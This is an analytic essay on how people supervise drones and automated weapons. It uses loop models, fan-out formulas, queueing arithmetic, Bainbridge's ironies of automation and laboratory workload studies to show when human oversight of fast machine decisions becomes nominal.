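# How people supervise unmanned systems, and when human oversight of fast machine decisions stops being real

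## What it means to supervise an unmanned system

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person on board. People steer it remotely, software steers it, or the two share the work. Examples include surveillance drones, armed aircraft, ground robots and gun batteries that shoot down incoming rockets. The word "unmanned" describes only the machine. The Predator and the smaller Shadow, both American drones, still need a crew of two each, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007). Armed forces have long wanted one person to run several machines instead.

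The work this leaves for people is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer does the moment-to-moment controlling. The person does this intermittently, sending a command, getting feedback, turning to something else and coming back. Cummings and colleagues describe the job as nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next takes it along its route, around no-fly zones and to its waypoints on time. The outermost is the mission, in which someone watches the sensor picture and decides how to respond. Checks on the aircraft's health run alongside all three loops and are easily neglected when the person gets busy. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too, and a person who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the mission. One person can therefore run several aircraft only if software handles the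 inner loops.

### One mission under four arrangements

Suppose an army sends a drone to find and destroy a truck-mounted rocket launcher in a wooded valley. (The mission and its numbers are fictional.)

Under manual control, the operator does nearly everything, and the mission doesn't proceed unless she acts. She takes off, holds height and heading, sweeps the camera, notices a long vehicle under the trees, compares it with the launchers she knows, looks for people nearby, gets her commander's permission, aims and fires.

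Management by consent means that the machine does not act until a person says yes. The software now flies the route and scans the picture. It marks the vehicle as a launcher, with 88 percent confidence, and proposes a strike. The drone circles while the operator looks, for as long as she wants if the launcher stays there, and it does not fire unless she approves.

Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. The software makes the same proposal but also starts a ten-second countdown, and it launches the missile when the countdown ends. The missile flies for 20 seconds, and the operator can divert it until five seconds before impact. Her decision window, the time between when she can first judge the intended action and when she can no longer stop it, is therefore 10 + 15 = 25 seconds. If she could not divert the missile after launch, the window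 would be ten seconds.

Under full autonomy, the operator makes all her judgements before she launches the drone, when she sets the search area, the type of target and the hours of operation. The drone then finds, selects and strikes the target, and she may learn of the strike afterwards.

Consent and exception differ most when the person is busy or distracted. Under consent, the system then misses a target, whereas under exception it can kill the people in a misidentified truck. But consent is slower because every action waits for the person, and with several drones the requests pile up. Cummings and colleagues think exception can work well for something like shutting down a nuclear reactor near a critical state, but can be dangerous in military command, where the situation is far more uncertain. Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system can set it to work either way.

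### Autonomy, function by function

Real machines mix these arrangements. The drone in the valley might fly home on its own if it loses its radio link, but need consent to fire. A "level of autonomy" therefore makes sense only for a given function, such as navigating, detecting, selecting a target or firing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the valley, the four stages are sweeping the camera, labelling the vehicle, proposing the strike and releasing the missile.

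Unlike a single level, the scheme can show when an operator keeps the final approval while software does the first three stages. She then judges the software's account of the valley, so the quality of her decision depends on how good that account is.

Soldiers and diplomats mostly use three broader categories. A person is in the loop if she must approve each action (consent), on the loop if she watches and can stop it (exception), and out of the loop if no one can intervene once the action has started. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons in much this way. The same machine can change category when its operating mode changes. Human Rights Watch reported that the South Korean SGR-1 sentry robot needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal said that it also had an automatic mode.

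Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on which task the loop covers. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping these terms, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. Official usage is also inconsistent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, counts some "fire and forget" missiles as "human in the loop" weapons because a person chose the target. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the 2012 US directive used "autonomous weapon system" for weapons both with and without human supervision.

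DiNapoli's more serious complaint is that the loop sets no standard for what the person in it contributes. An operator who isn't paying attention is still in the loop. For example, an operator certifies targets for C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. But the military analyst Peter Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, put the time for a veto at half a second and thought few operators were willing to overrule the machine. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision is that limited, whatever the operator's formal role.

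### What supervision demands of the person

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the valley, an operator with full situation awareness sees a long vehicle under the trees, recognizes it as a launcher and knows its crew will probably drive off within minutes. An operator can also see the vehicle without knowing what it is or what its crew is likely to do. Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking operators where objects were and what those objects were about to do.

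Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events during long monitoring. It matters more with automation, which removes the manual work that kept the operator occupied. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result.

Workload is the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task takes up, and overload is demand beyond that capacity. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also pick which scale mattered more in each of the fifteen possible pairs. The score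 is the average of the six ratings, weighted by how often each scale was picked. The questionnaire costs little to use and its scores are easy to compare across studies, but it records opinions after the event, and a single score for an hour's work doesn't show whether fifty minutes were dull and ten were frantic.

Physiological signals fill some of that gap. Heart rate and its variability, pupil width and the brain's electrical activity all change with mental effort, and sensors can track them second by second without interrupting the task. These signals are hard to interpret on their own because fear also speeds up the heart and a dim room also widens the pupils.

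Workload often falls as automation rises, but Cummings and colleagues caution that automation can also increase workload and lead to complacency, fading skills and a loss of situation awareness.

### Real and nominal oversight

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally in charge of approving or stopping an action but could not in practice change the outcome. Real oversight requires the person to have knowledge, time, ability and power all at once.

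These conditions overlap with those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. The paper defines an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power (she can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about her situation), self-control (she can decide on a course of action and follow it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly).

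| Condition | What the person needs | How it might fail in the valley | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The facts that bear on the action | The screen shows "launcher" and leaves out the 12 percent of doubt | Epistemic access |
| Time | Long enough to judge and act within the decision window | Another drone holds her attention for 20 of the 25 seconds | None; time pressure counts as an influence |
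| Ability | Sufficient training and alertness | She is ten hours into a shift and has never seen the software err | Self-control, in part |
| Power | A working means of stopping the action, and freedom to use it | The radio link drops, or her orders forbid a veto | Causal power, and part of self-control |

The idea behind the knowledge condition is old. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that automation caused trouble because it gave poor feedback, not because there was too much of it. Equipment that runs smoothly in normal conditions may give the people in charge too little information about what it is doing, which leaves them poorly prepared when it meets a situation it can't handle.

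The two accounts differ on time. Sterz and colleagues argue that time pressure can undermine the other conditions, since a few seconds may be too few to understand a warning, and an override available for a split second barely counts as one. Their reasoning is sound, but time is worth checking separately because it is often what runs out first with fast machines, and it can be measured in seconds. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, also makes time a requirement. As DiNapoli reports his view, a legitimate decision to kill needs an accountable person who is trained and well informed and has enough time to deliberate.

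How much time an overseer needs depends on the judgement. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, which seems right, since the danger is plain and a needless stop does little harm. Telling a rocket launcher from a timber lorry under trees takes longer. Suppose the operator in the valley takes 8 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to study the picture and 4 to find and press the control. She needs 27 seconds but has only 25, so she is too late to stop the missile, even with a good screen, proper training and a working button.

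An overseer can appear to have power without having it. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that is broken or an intervention that the organisation ignores by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive. Some military cases will fall between the two. For example, they note that an operator who must write a report after every override may stop overriding. Lack of choice may also affect more than power. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than those who had one. These feelings were self-reported, and participants may have felt less knowledgeable without actually knowing less.

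The table has no row for fitting intentions. An overseer who does not care about preventing harm will be ineffective no matter how good her console is, and designers can do little about ill will. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which discusses the same four conditions, suggests only that more satisfying work might make the right intentions more likely. But an unwilling operator's failure differs from nominal oversight because she could still have changed the outcome.

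Another objection is that this puts too much weight on the last person in the chain. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that designers and commanders also exercise control, through training data, interfaces and limits on where and when a weapon may operate, and that operators in some ways have the least control. This is a fair point, and well-chosen limits may well protect more civilians than a hurried veto. But a commander who sets those limits at dawn can't foresee that a school bus will stop beside the launcher at noon. Whether the operator could have stopped the strike is also a separate question from whether the earlier decisions amount to "meaningful human control", a disputed legal phrase.

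### Why forces want one person over many machines

Crews are scarce and expensive. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, list the advantages of needing fewer operators per aircraft: less training, less variety in training and lower manpower costs.

Radio links are vulnerable as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the expected benefit of autonomous weapons as the ability to operate where communications are degraded or denied. Jamming can leave the operator unable to see what the drone is doing or to stop it, so if the drone keeps fighting without its link, no one can intervene during that time.

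Speed also affects supervision. The German Mantis gun system can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2020 the American general Terrence O'Shaughnessy told senators that forces had to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" to act at "the speed of relevance". In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that a human could remain in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli quotes both men.

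Jamming and speed are reasons to let machines act without waiting for a person, while the shortage of crews is a reason to have each person supervise more machines. How many machines one person can supervise depends on how long each can be left alone and how much attention it needs when the operator comes back to it.

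## Models of how many machines, and how fast, one person can supervise

The simplest model uses just those two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long she then needs to put it right. Fan-out (FO), the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, follows from the two:

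FO = NT / IT + 1

Suppose an operator can leave each drone alone for 120 seconds and then has to spend 20 seconds on it. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are invented.) After dealing with the first drone, she has 120 seconds before it needs her again, which is enough for six others at 20 seconds each. She can therefore supervise 120/20 + 1 = 7 drones, but with an eighth, some drone would always be overdue.

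Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives fan-out from the share of a person's attention that each robot takes up. Here each drone takes up 20 seconds in every 140, or one seventh, so seven drones take up all of the person's attention.

A longer neglect time raises fan-out but doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can neglect a slower robot for longer because it takes longer to reach its next obstacle, but the robot also takes longer to do the job. Neglect time also depends on the operator, because someone who distrusts a robot steps in sooner, and on what performance counts as acceptable. A survey robot that wanders off course for a minute loses only that time, but an armed drone can do irreversible harm with one shot. If a person must check every shot, the drone's neglect time ends whenever it is ready to fire.

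The formula also describes an operator with perfect timing, who turns to each robot exactly when its performance falls to the lower limit and leaves exactly when it is good enough again. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo point this out in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* and call it a severe limitation. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the measure ignores false alarms, which take up an operator's time when nothing is wrong.

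### Adding the time machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for delays. People solve hard problems one at a time, so machines queue for attention (WTQ). Sometimes the operator doesn't realize that a machine needs her, and it waits until she does (WTSA, for lost situation awareness). A machine also waits while she gets her bearings after switching from another one and works out what to do. Cummings and Mitchell count that last delay as part of interaction time and add the other two:

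FO = NT / (IT + WTQ + WTSA) + 1

If the drones in the example wait 20 seconds on average before the operator gets to them, fan-out drops from 7 to 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on strikes against air defences. Each person used one of four planning aids: a table, a timeline, a timeline with computer recommendations, or a timeline with management by exception, which gave the operator 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing. In the busier sessions, including the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the aid. The smallest reduction, 36 percent, was for management by exception, which should have removed most of the waiting.

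Lost situation awareness caused most of the delay, accounting for 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones. Queueing accounted for the least. An aid that recommended ways to smooth out the operators' schedule seems to have made things worse, as operators who got the recommendations became fixated on the schedule and lost track of the drones.

These percentages compare one prediction with another. Everyone in the experiment supervised four drones, so it didn't measure how many they could have managed. Only three people used each aid, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from so few.

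Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested both formulas in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. Participants used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze, and did best with between four and six. The original formula's predictions varied with the sessions used to measure its inputs. People with only two robots kept interfering with them, which shortened the measured neglect time and so lowered the predicted fan-out. Adding waiting times made the predictions more consistent, but also too low. Cummings and Mitchell had intended their formula to set an upper limit, but participants managed more robots than it predicted.

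A simulation of the whole team can do better than either formula. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) models how vehicles behave with and without an operator's attention, and how operators choose which vehicle to help. The model predicted the effects of changes to the interface or the vehicles' autonomy reasonably well. In the same project, operators often failed to notice that they had taken on too many vehicles, so a commander can't count on them to report it.

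Even when it includes waiting times, the fan-out formula is circular, because the time a machine spends in the queue depends on the number of machines, which the formula is supposed to find. Fan-out is also an average, so it doesn't show how often a decision comes too late.

### Queues and the decision window

Suppose each machine needs a decision every 60 seconds on average, each decision takes 5 seconds on average, and the decision window is 15 seconds. If requests came at even intervals and every decision took exactly 5 seconds, one person could handle twelve machines and never be late. The original fan-out formula gives the same answer, since each machine runs for 55 seconds and then needs attention for 5: 55/5 + 1 = 12.

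Real requests bunch up, and some decisions take longer than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much this matters. In its simplest model, requests arrive at random and one person handles them in order of arrival. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive per second, and μ the number that the supervisor could finish per second if she never had to wait for work. Myers, in *M/M/1 Residence Time Distribution*, a set of lecture notes, derives the share of requests finished within t seconds of arriving:

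share finished in time = 1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t)

The derivation starts with a request that arrives with n others ahead of it. The supervisor must finish those n requests first, so the new one is done after n + 1 completions. Averaging over every possible n gives a formula that depends only on the spare capacity, μ − λ, and the time available.

In the example μ is 1/5, or 0.2 per second. Six machines send 6/60 = 0.1 requests per second, which leaves a spare capacity of 0.1. The share finished within 15 seconds is then 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78 percent. The same calculation for other fleets gives:

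| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average time from request to decision | Decisions finished within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 6 s | 92% |
| 6 | 50% | 10 s | 78% |
| 8 | 67% | 15 s | 63% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 s | 39% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 s | 22% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

Going from ten machines to eleven adds only a tenth to the work but halves the spare capacity, so the average time doubles. The supervisor also starts to fail well before she looks overloaded. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly when people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With eight machines, she would be busy less than that, but more than a third of the decisions would still be late. To get 90 percent of decisions made in time, a force could give her only two machines.

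With ten machines, the supervisor gets about ten requests a minute and is late for six of them. Under consent, the machines never fire those six shots, and if they are defending a base, incoming rockets may get through. Under exception, the machines fire all six before she has finished checking them, so her oversight of those shots is nominal, even though she is alert, well trained and has a working veto.

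Faster decisions help more than a longer window. With ten machines, doubling the window from 15 to 30 seconds raises the share of decisions made in time from 39 to 63 percent, while halving the average handling time from 5 to 2.5 seconds raises it to 97 percent. This is a reason to be wary of judging oversight by speed, because in the model a decision is finished when the supervisor presses a key, whether or not she has looked at the picture.

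The table is too pessimistic about large fleets. With eleven machines, the formula implies that an average of eleven requests are waiting or being handled, enough to have every machine stuck, yet new requests keep coming. Under consent, a machine may send nothing more until it gets an answer. If each machine sends its next request an average of 60 seconds after its last answer, the supervisor finishes about 71 percent of requests in time with ten machines and 66 percent with eleven. Under exception, the machines don't wait, but a supervisor who skips requests whose window has already closed would also do better than the table shows.

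However, assuming random arrivals can be too optimistic. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a centre where remote operators help autonomous vehicles, and concludes that the size of a burst of requests affects performance more than the average rate does. If six drones cross a ridge together and all find possible targets at once, even a supervisor who is idle at that moment and takes exactly 5 seconds over each will finish the last three after 20, 25 and 30 seconds, all too late.

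One way to shorten the queue is to have machines send fewer requests. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots learn when to join the queue for the operator and when to carry on alone, at the risk of failing without help. This makes sense for a robot that may get stuck behind a rock, but with a weapon, software would decide which attacks a person gets to judge.

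### Why rare errors teach people to accept

Even a supervisor with plenty of time can be wrong in most of her rejections if the machine is nearly always right. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that she rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the 990 sound ones. On average she rejects 9 wrong recommendations and 49.5 sound ones, so only about 15 percent of her rejections are correct.

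Because there are 99 sound recommendations for every wrong one, even a small rate of false rejections outweighs the errors she catches, although her judgement isn't bad. If she later learns what the targets really were, she will find that she was usually wrong to overrule the machine, and will naturally conclude that she should overrule it less. She would conclude the same from her overall score, since she makes the right call on 949.5 of the 1,000 recommendations but would have been right on 990 if she had approved everything without looking.

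If the machine is more accurate, a smaller share of her rejections are right. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and she still catches errors and rejects sound recommendations at the same rates, fewer than 2 percent of her rejections are right. With the original machine, she would have to reject fewer than one sound recommendation in a hundred, while still catching nine errors out of ten, for half of her rejections to be right.

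But the supervisor's score counts both kinds of mistake equally, and they are rarely equally bad. Her checking prevents 9 wrong strikes but also 49.5 sound ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than 5.5 times as bad as a missed opportunity. If the wrong strikes would kill civilians and most of the missed targets will turn up again, she should keep checking. A commander who ranked supervisors by how often they made the right call would discourage them from checking.

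What a supervisor learns also depends on feedback. If she calls off a strike on a truck, she may never find out what the truck was, and then she can't learn from the decision if it was a mistake. The arithmetic explains why a conscientious person might come to accept whatever the machine proposes, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The most influential argument about supervising automation, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is qualitative. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In her account, designers see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. They automate what they can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These usually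 include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from automation needs skills that the automation has stopped her from practising. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced again. The operator also needs a sense of what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to develop. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. An operator who has to act at once has very little information. Because she takes over only when something has gone wrong, she also needs more skill than usual, despite her lack of recent practice.

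Citing earlier vigilance research, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also argues that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is the same danger as in the rare-error example, except that it can arise without operators learning that their rejections were wrong.

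Bainbridge's argument about speed is the one that applies most directly to automated weapons. A plant installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The human monitor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the monitor's judgement should prevail when they disagree. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

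Bainbridge applies this conclusion only to decisions that designers can fully specify, such as how to keep a reactor's pressure within limits. Calculating where to aim at an incoming rocket is a similar problem, and nobody could usefully check that calculation as it happens. But no one can write complete rules for deciding whether the people beside a truck are soldiers or farmers. A supervisor who has time can contribute to that decision, because she may know something the software doesn't.

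Bainbridge's remedies also depend on time. An operator can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while she works out what is wrong, but a process that can fail within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't build one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the process. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For a weapon, that would mean giving up some of the speed that was the reason for automating it.

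Bainbridge adds that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, since its operators get so little practice at stepping in. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to her own discipline. They argue that its standard remedies, including training, procedures and better design, can also worsen the problems they address.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people let a computer do most of the work when their workload was light, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. If that holds generally, a busy supervisor won't necessarily defer to the machine, but may override it without good reason.

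### What the models leave out

In the queueing example, the supervisor works at the same speed throughout her shift. Some models allow for fatigue. A survey of queueing research, *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), describes one by Savla and Frazzoli in which the time a task takes depends on how busy the operator has recently been. The model in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) also schedules breaks. When the operator's recent workload rises above a set limit, the system suggests a rest long enough to bring the workload back to the best level. During the rest, someone else has to cover the operator's machines, or the machines have to stop and wait.

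*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models remote supervision of self-driving cars by a group of supervisors who take requests from a common queue. In the earlier example, two supervisors with ten machines each finish 39 percent of decisions in time. If they share all twenty machines, they finish about 59 percent, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. This calculation leaves out the time spent briefing each other and the risk that each assumes the other is dealing with a problem. The calculation also shows why keeping every operator fully occupied is a poor goal. Whetten and colleagues found in simulations of robot teams that operators may be more effective with some capacity to spare.

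Most of these models also treat each machine's task as separate. In practice, one drone may be tracking the truck that another is about to strike, while a third relays the video from both. If the third fails, the supervisor faces three problems at once and can't solve them one by one, because each answer depends on the others. Linked machines can also save the supervisor work, for example when one command sends a whole group to search an area.

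An enemy will try to add to the supervisor's workload. In the queueing example, a supervisor of six machines finishes 78 percent of decisions in time. If the enemy uses enough decoys to trigger five more requests a minute, her workload matches that of a supervisor of eleven machines, and the figure drops to 22 percent. The enemy could also hold the decoys back and use them all at once just before the real attack.

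## Laboratory experiments on workload and the number of machines

In experiments, people who fall behind change how they work, whereas the queueing models assume that an overloaded supervisor keeps handling requests in order and falls further behind. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe what operators did in what appears to be the same twelve-person experiment that supplied their waiting times.

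Each operator supervised four simulated drones, which flew themselves, and had to keep them on schedule as new threats and targets appeared, superiors changed their orders, and some drones developed faults and had to return to base. Everyone did one 30-minute session with seven of these events and another with thirteen, sometimes two or three in a minute. In the quieter session, operators coped whichever of the four planning aids they used. In the busier one, performance generally dropped, and some operators reached what Cummings and Mitchell call cognitive saturation, where they could no longer combine information from several sources or prioritize their tasks.

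Saturated operators either ignored some of their drones or tried to keep up with all of them. One man, who concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets, and one of his drones strayed slightly into a danger area. Another man tried to manage all four. He left one drone circling a target for nearly five minutes before he noticed, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that ignoring some drones for short periods is the better strategy. This would be risky with armed drones under management by exception, because a drone that the operator ignores still attacks.

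Operators also attacked targets they should have left alone. A text message occasionally cancelled a target, and the operator then had to call off the strike. The twelve operators destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones. The busier sessions nominally had three cancellations per operator instead of two, but the error rate still rose, from about 4 to 19 percent.

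The operators with management by exception had the fewest tasks and scored best on questions about what was currently happening, but they destroyed more cancelled targets than operators who had a timeline, with or without recommendations. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that these operators let the computer fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. However, the difference could be due to chance, and operators with the plain table, who had to fire every weapon themselves, also destroyed more cancelled targets than those with a timeline.

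Experiments also disagree about which arrangement is best. Cummings and Mitchell cite a study by Ruff and colleagues in which people ran up to four simulated drones and did best under consent, and a follow-up in which the advantage disappeared. In Cummings and Mitchell's own busier sessions, the timeline with recommendations, which they consider the aid closest to consent, did worst. Its forecasts of busy periods were dependable for the next five minutes but much less so for ten or fifteen minutes ahead. Operators under stress treated all the forecasts as equally likely and kept asking for postponements, which added to their work. The way an aid presents its advice can therefore matter as much as whether the operator or the machine has the final say.

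### How often the software should ask

An automated planner can keep improving its plan as the situation changes, but an operator has to review each new version. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often the planner should prompt the operator to do this in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe the simulator they used in detail in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. One person supervises two unarmed drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone, which together search for targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. The planner proposes which vehicle should do each task, and the operator can accept, reject or change its proposals. Only the operator can decide whether a target is hostile and approve a missile launch.

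Hart (2010) describes an experiment with 33 people in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In ten-minute sessions, participants were prompted to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each person tried all three rates, in varying order. Rapid replanning could overload operators and worsen the whole system's performance. People who replanned when prompted did better than those who followed their own timing. According to Cummings and colleagues, operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

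The evidence on prompt rates is stronger than the evidence on following prompts. The experimenters set the rates, so they can attribute differences between sessions to the rates. But participants chose whether to follow the prompts, and those who did may have differed in other ways. For example, people with video game experience cooperated more with the planner, and people with a negative attitude to drones performed worse. The prompts were also about schedules, so the result doesn't mean that an operator should be as quick to accept a proposal to fire.

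Besides asking operators less often, a system can spare them effort by letting them give the planner several goals at once. Clare and colleagues let people set the planner's goals during the mission, such as finding new targets or tracking known ones. Operators who could combine several goals had better situation awareness and more spare mental capacity than those who could pick only one, and they changed the goals less often. Mission performance did not differ significantly.

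### Long shifts with little to do

At the slowest rate, even the people who usually followed the planner's prompts replanned more often than they were prompted to. This led Hart to ask what people do on a mission with almost nothing to do. She slowed the vehicles in the same simulator to a tenth of their speed and lengthened the session from ten minutes to four hours. Only four targets appeared, at most one each hour, and the planner prompted people for a decision every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Thirty-nine people took part, and thirty produced usable data. They worked in groups of three in a mock command room, each on a separate mission. They had snacks, magazines, the internet and one another's company, and cameras recorded what they did.

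The mission required an average of 1.87 percent of participants' time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were actually busy for 11.4 percent, about 27 minutes, because they ordered extra searches and revised schedules without being asked. These figures exclude time spent only watching. The rate of prompts did not significantly affect total busy time, since participants with fewer prompts found other things to do.

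On average, participants gave the display their full attention for 34 percent of the session. For another 22 percent they watched it while eating, stretching or chatting, and for the remaining 44 percent they didn't watch it. One participant slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention kept declining until the third hour and then levelled off, but these hourly averages are too coarse to test Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching.

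The extra activity had mixed effects. People who did more found targets and destroyed hostile ones faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets, apparently because they kept interrupting the planner. They also answered fewer of the command centre's questions correctly. Hart had hoped to test the Yerkes-Dodson law, which holds that performance is best at a moderate workload, but couldn't because participants given different workloads all drifted to about the same one.

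The best performer, a 19-year-old student with no military or gaming experience, gave the display her full attention for 75 percent of the session. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument, turning back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Hart concludes that distraction need not harm performance if people switch back often enough. How often is enough depends on how long the operator has to decide. The runner-up started a new check every 86 seconds on average, which was often enough in Hart's slow simulation, but the 25-second window in the wooded valley could open and close between checks.

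An alert can bring a distracted operator back to the screen. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested alerts on people watching autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft for rare hazards. Participants rated their situation awareness higher with alerts they could feel, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual alerts alone, without a higher workload. These ratings show that participants felt better informed, which is weaker evidence than finding that they noticed more hazards.

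Video game players did well in the fast replanning experiment, but in Hart's slow one they were worse at destroying hostile targets. She suspects that they were used to more stimulation. If so, an air force that picks operators by a hectic ten-minute test may get people poorly suited to a quiet night shift.

### When the number of machines changes

In the experiments so far, the number of machines stayed fixed during a session. In combat it changes as drones crash, run low on power or join from another unit. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies of the effect of these changes, with 16 and 18 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. Participants then said what colour it had been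 and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

The first study used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between clips. The second used 8 to 24 and changed it by up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each workload rating with ratings for the same number of drones when the previous clip had also shown that number. After a small increase, people usually rated their workload the same or lower, but after a small decrease they usually rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier strain remained. These small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

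Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones a few at a time and removing them in larger groups. They think a large change shocks operators into a mental reset, and several participants described big jumps as stressful. However, they state this hypothesis differently in the abstract and the main text. In the abstract, they predict that a large enough change will override the effects of small ones, which fits the ratings. In the main text, they predict that larger jumps will move workload ratings further from the baseline, but the ratings moved less.

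A simpler explanation for the ratings after small changes is that people stay near their previous score when two clips look alike. Someone who has just given twelve drones a 5 may give ten drones nearly the same score, while someone coming from eight drones would stay near a lower score. That would produce both effects without any lasting strain. After a large jump, the difference would be obvious, so people would no longer stay near their previous score. Heart rate or pupil width could help separate the two explanations, but the studies relied on self-ratings.

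The results are also tentative because Hunt and colleagues read the patterns from graphs and report no significance tests. A seven-second clip can't show whether strain lasts for minutes. The researchers acknowledge that a computer could easily report that a drone has vanished. The task therefore measures how well people keep track of many moving objects, which is only a small part of a supervisor's job.

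### Why published capacities differ

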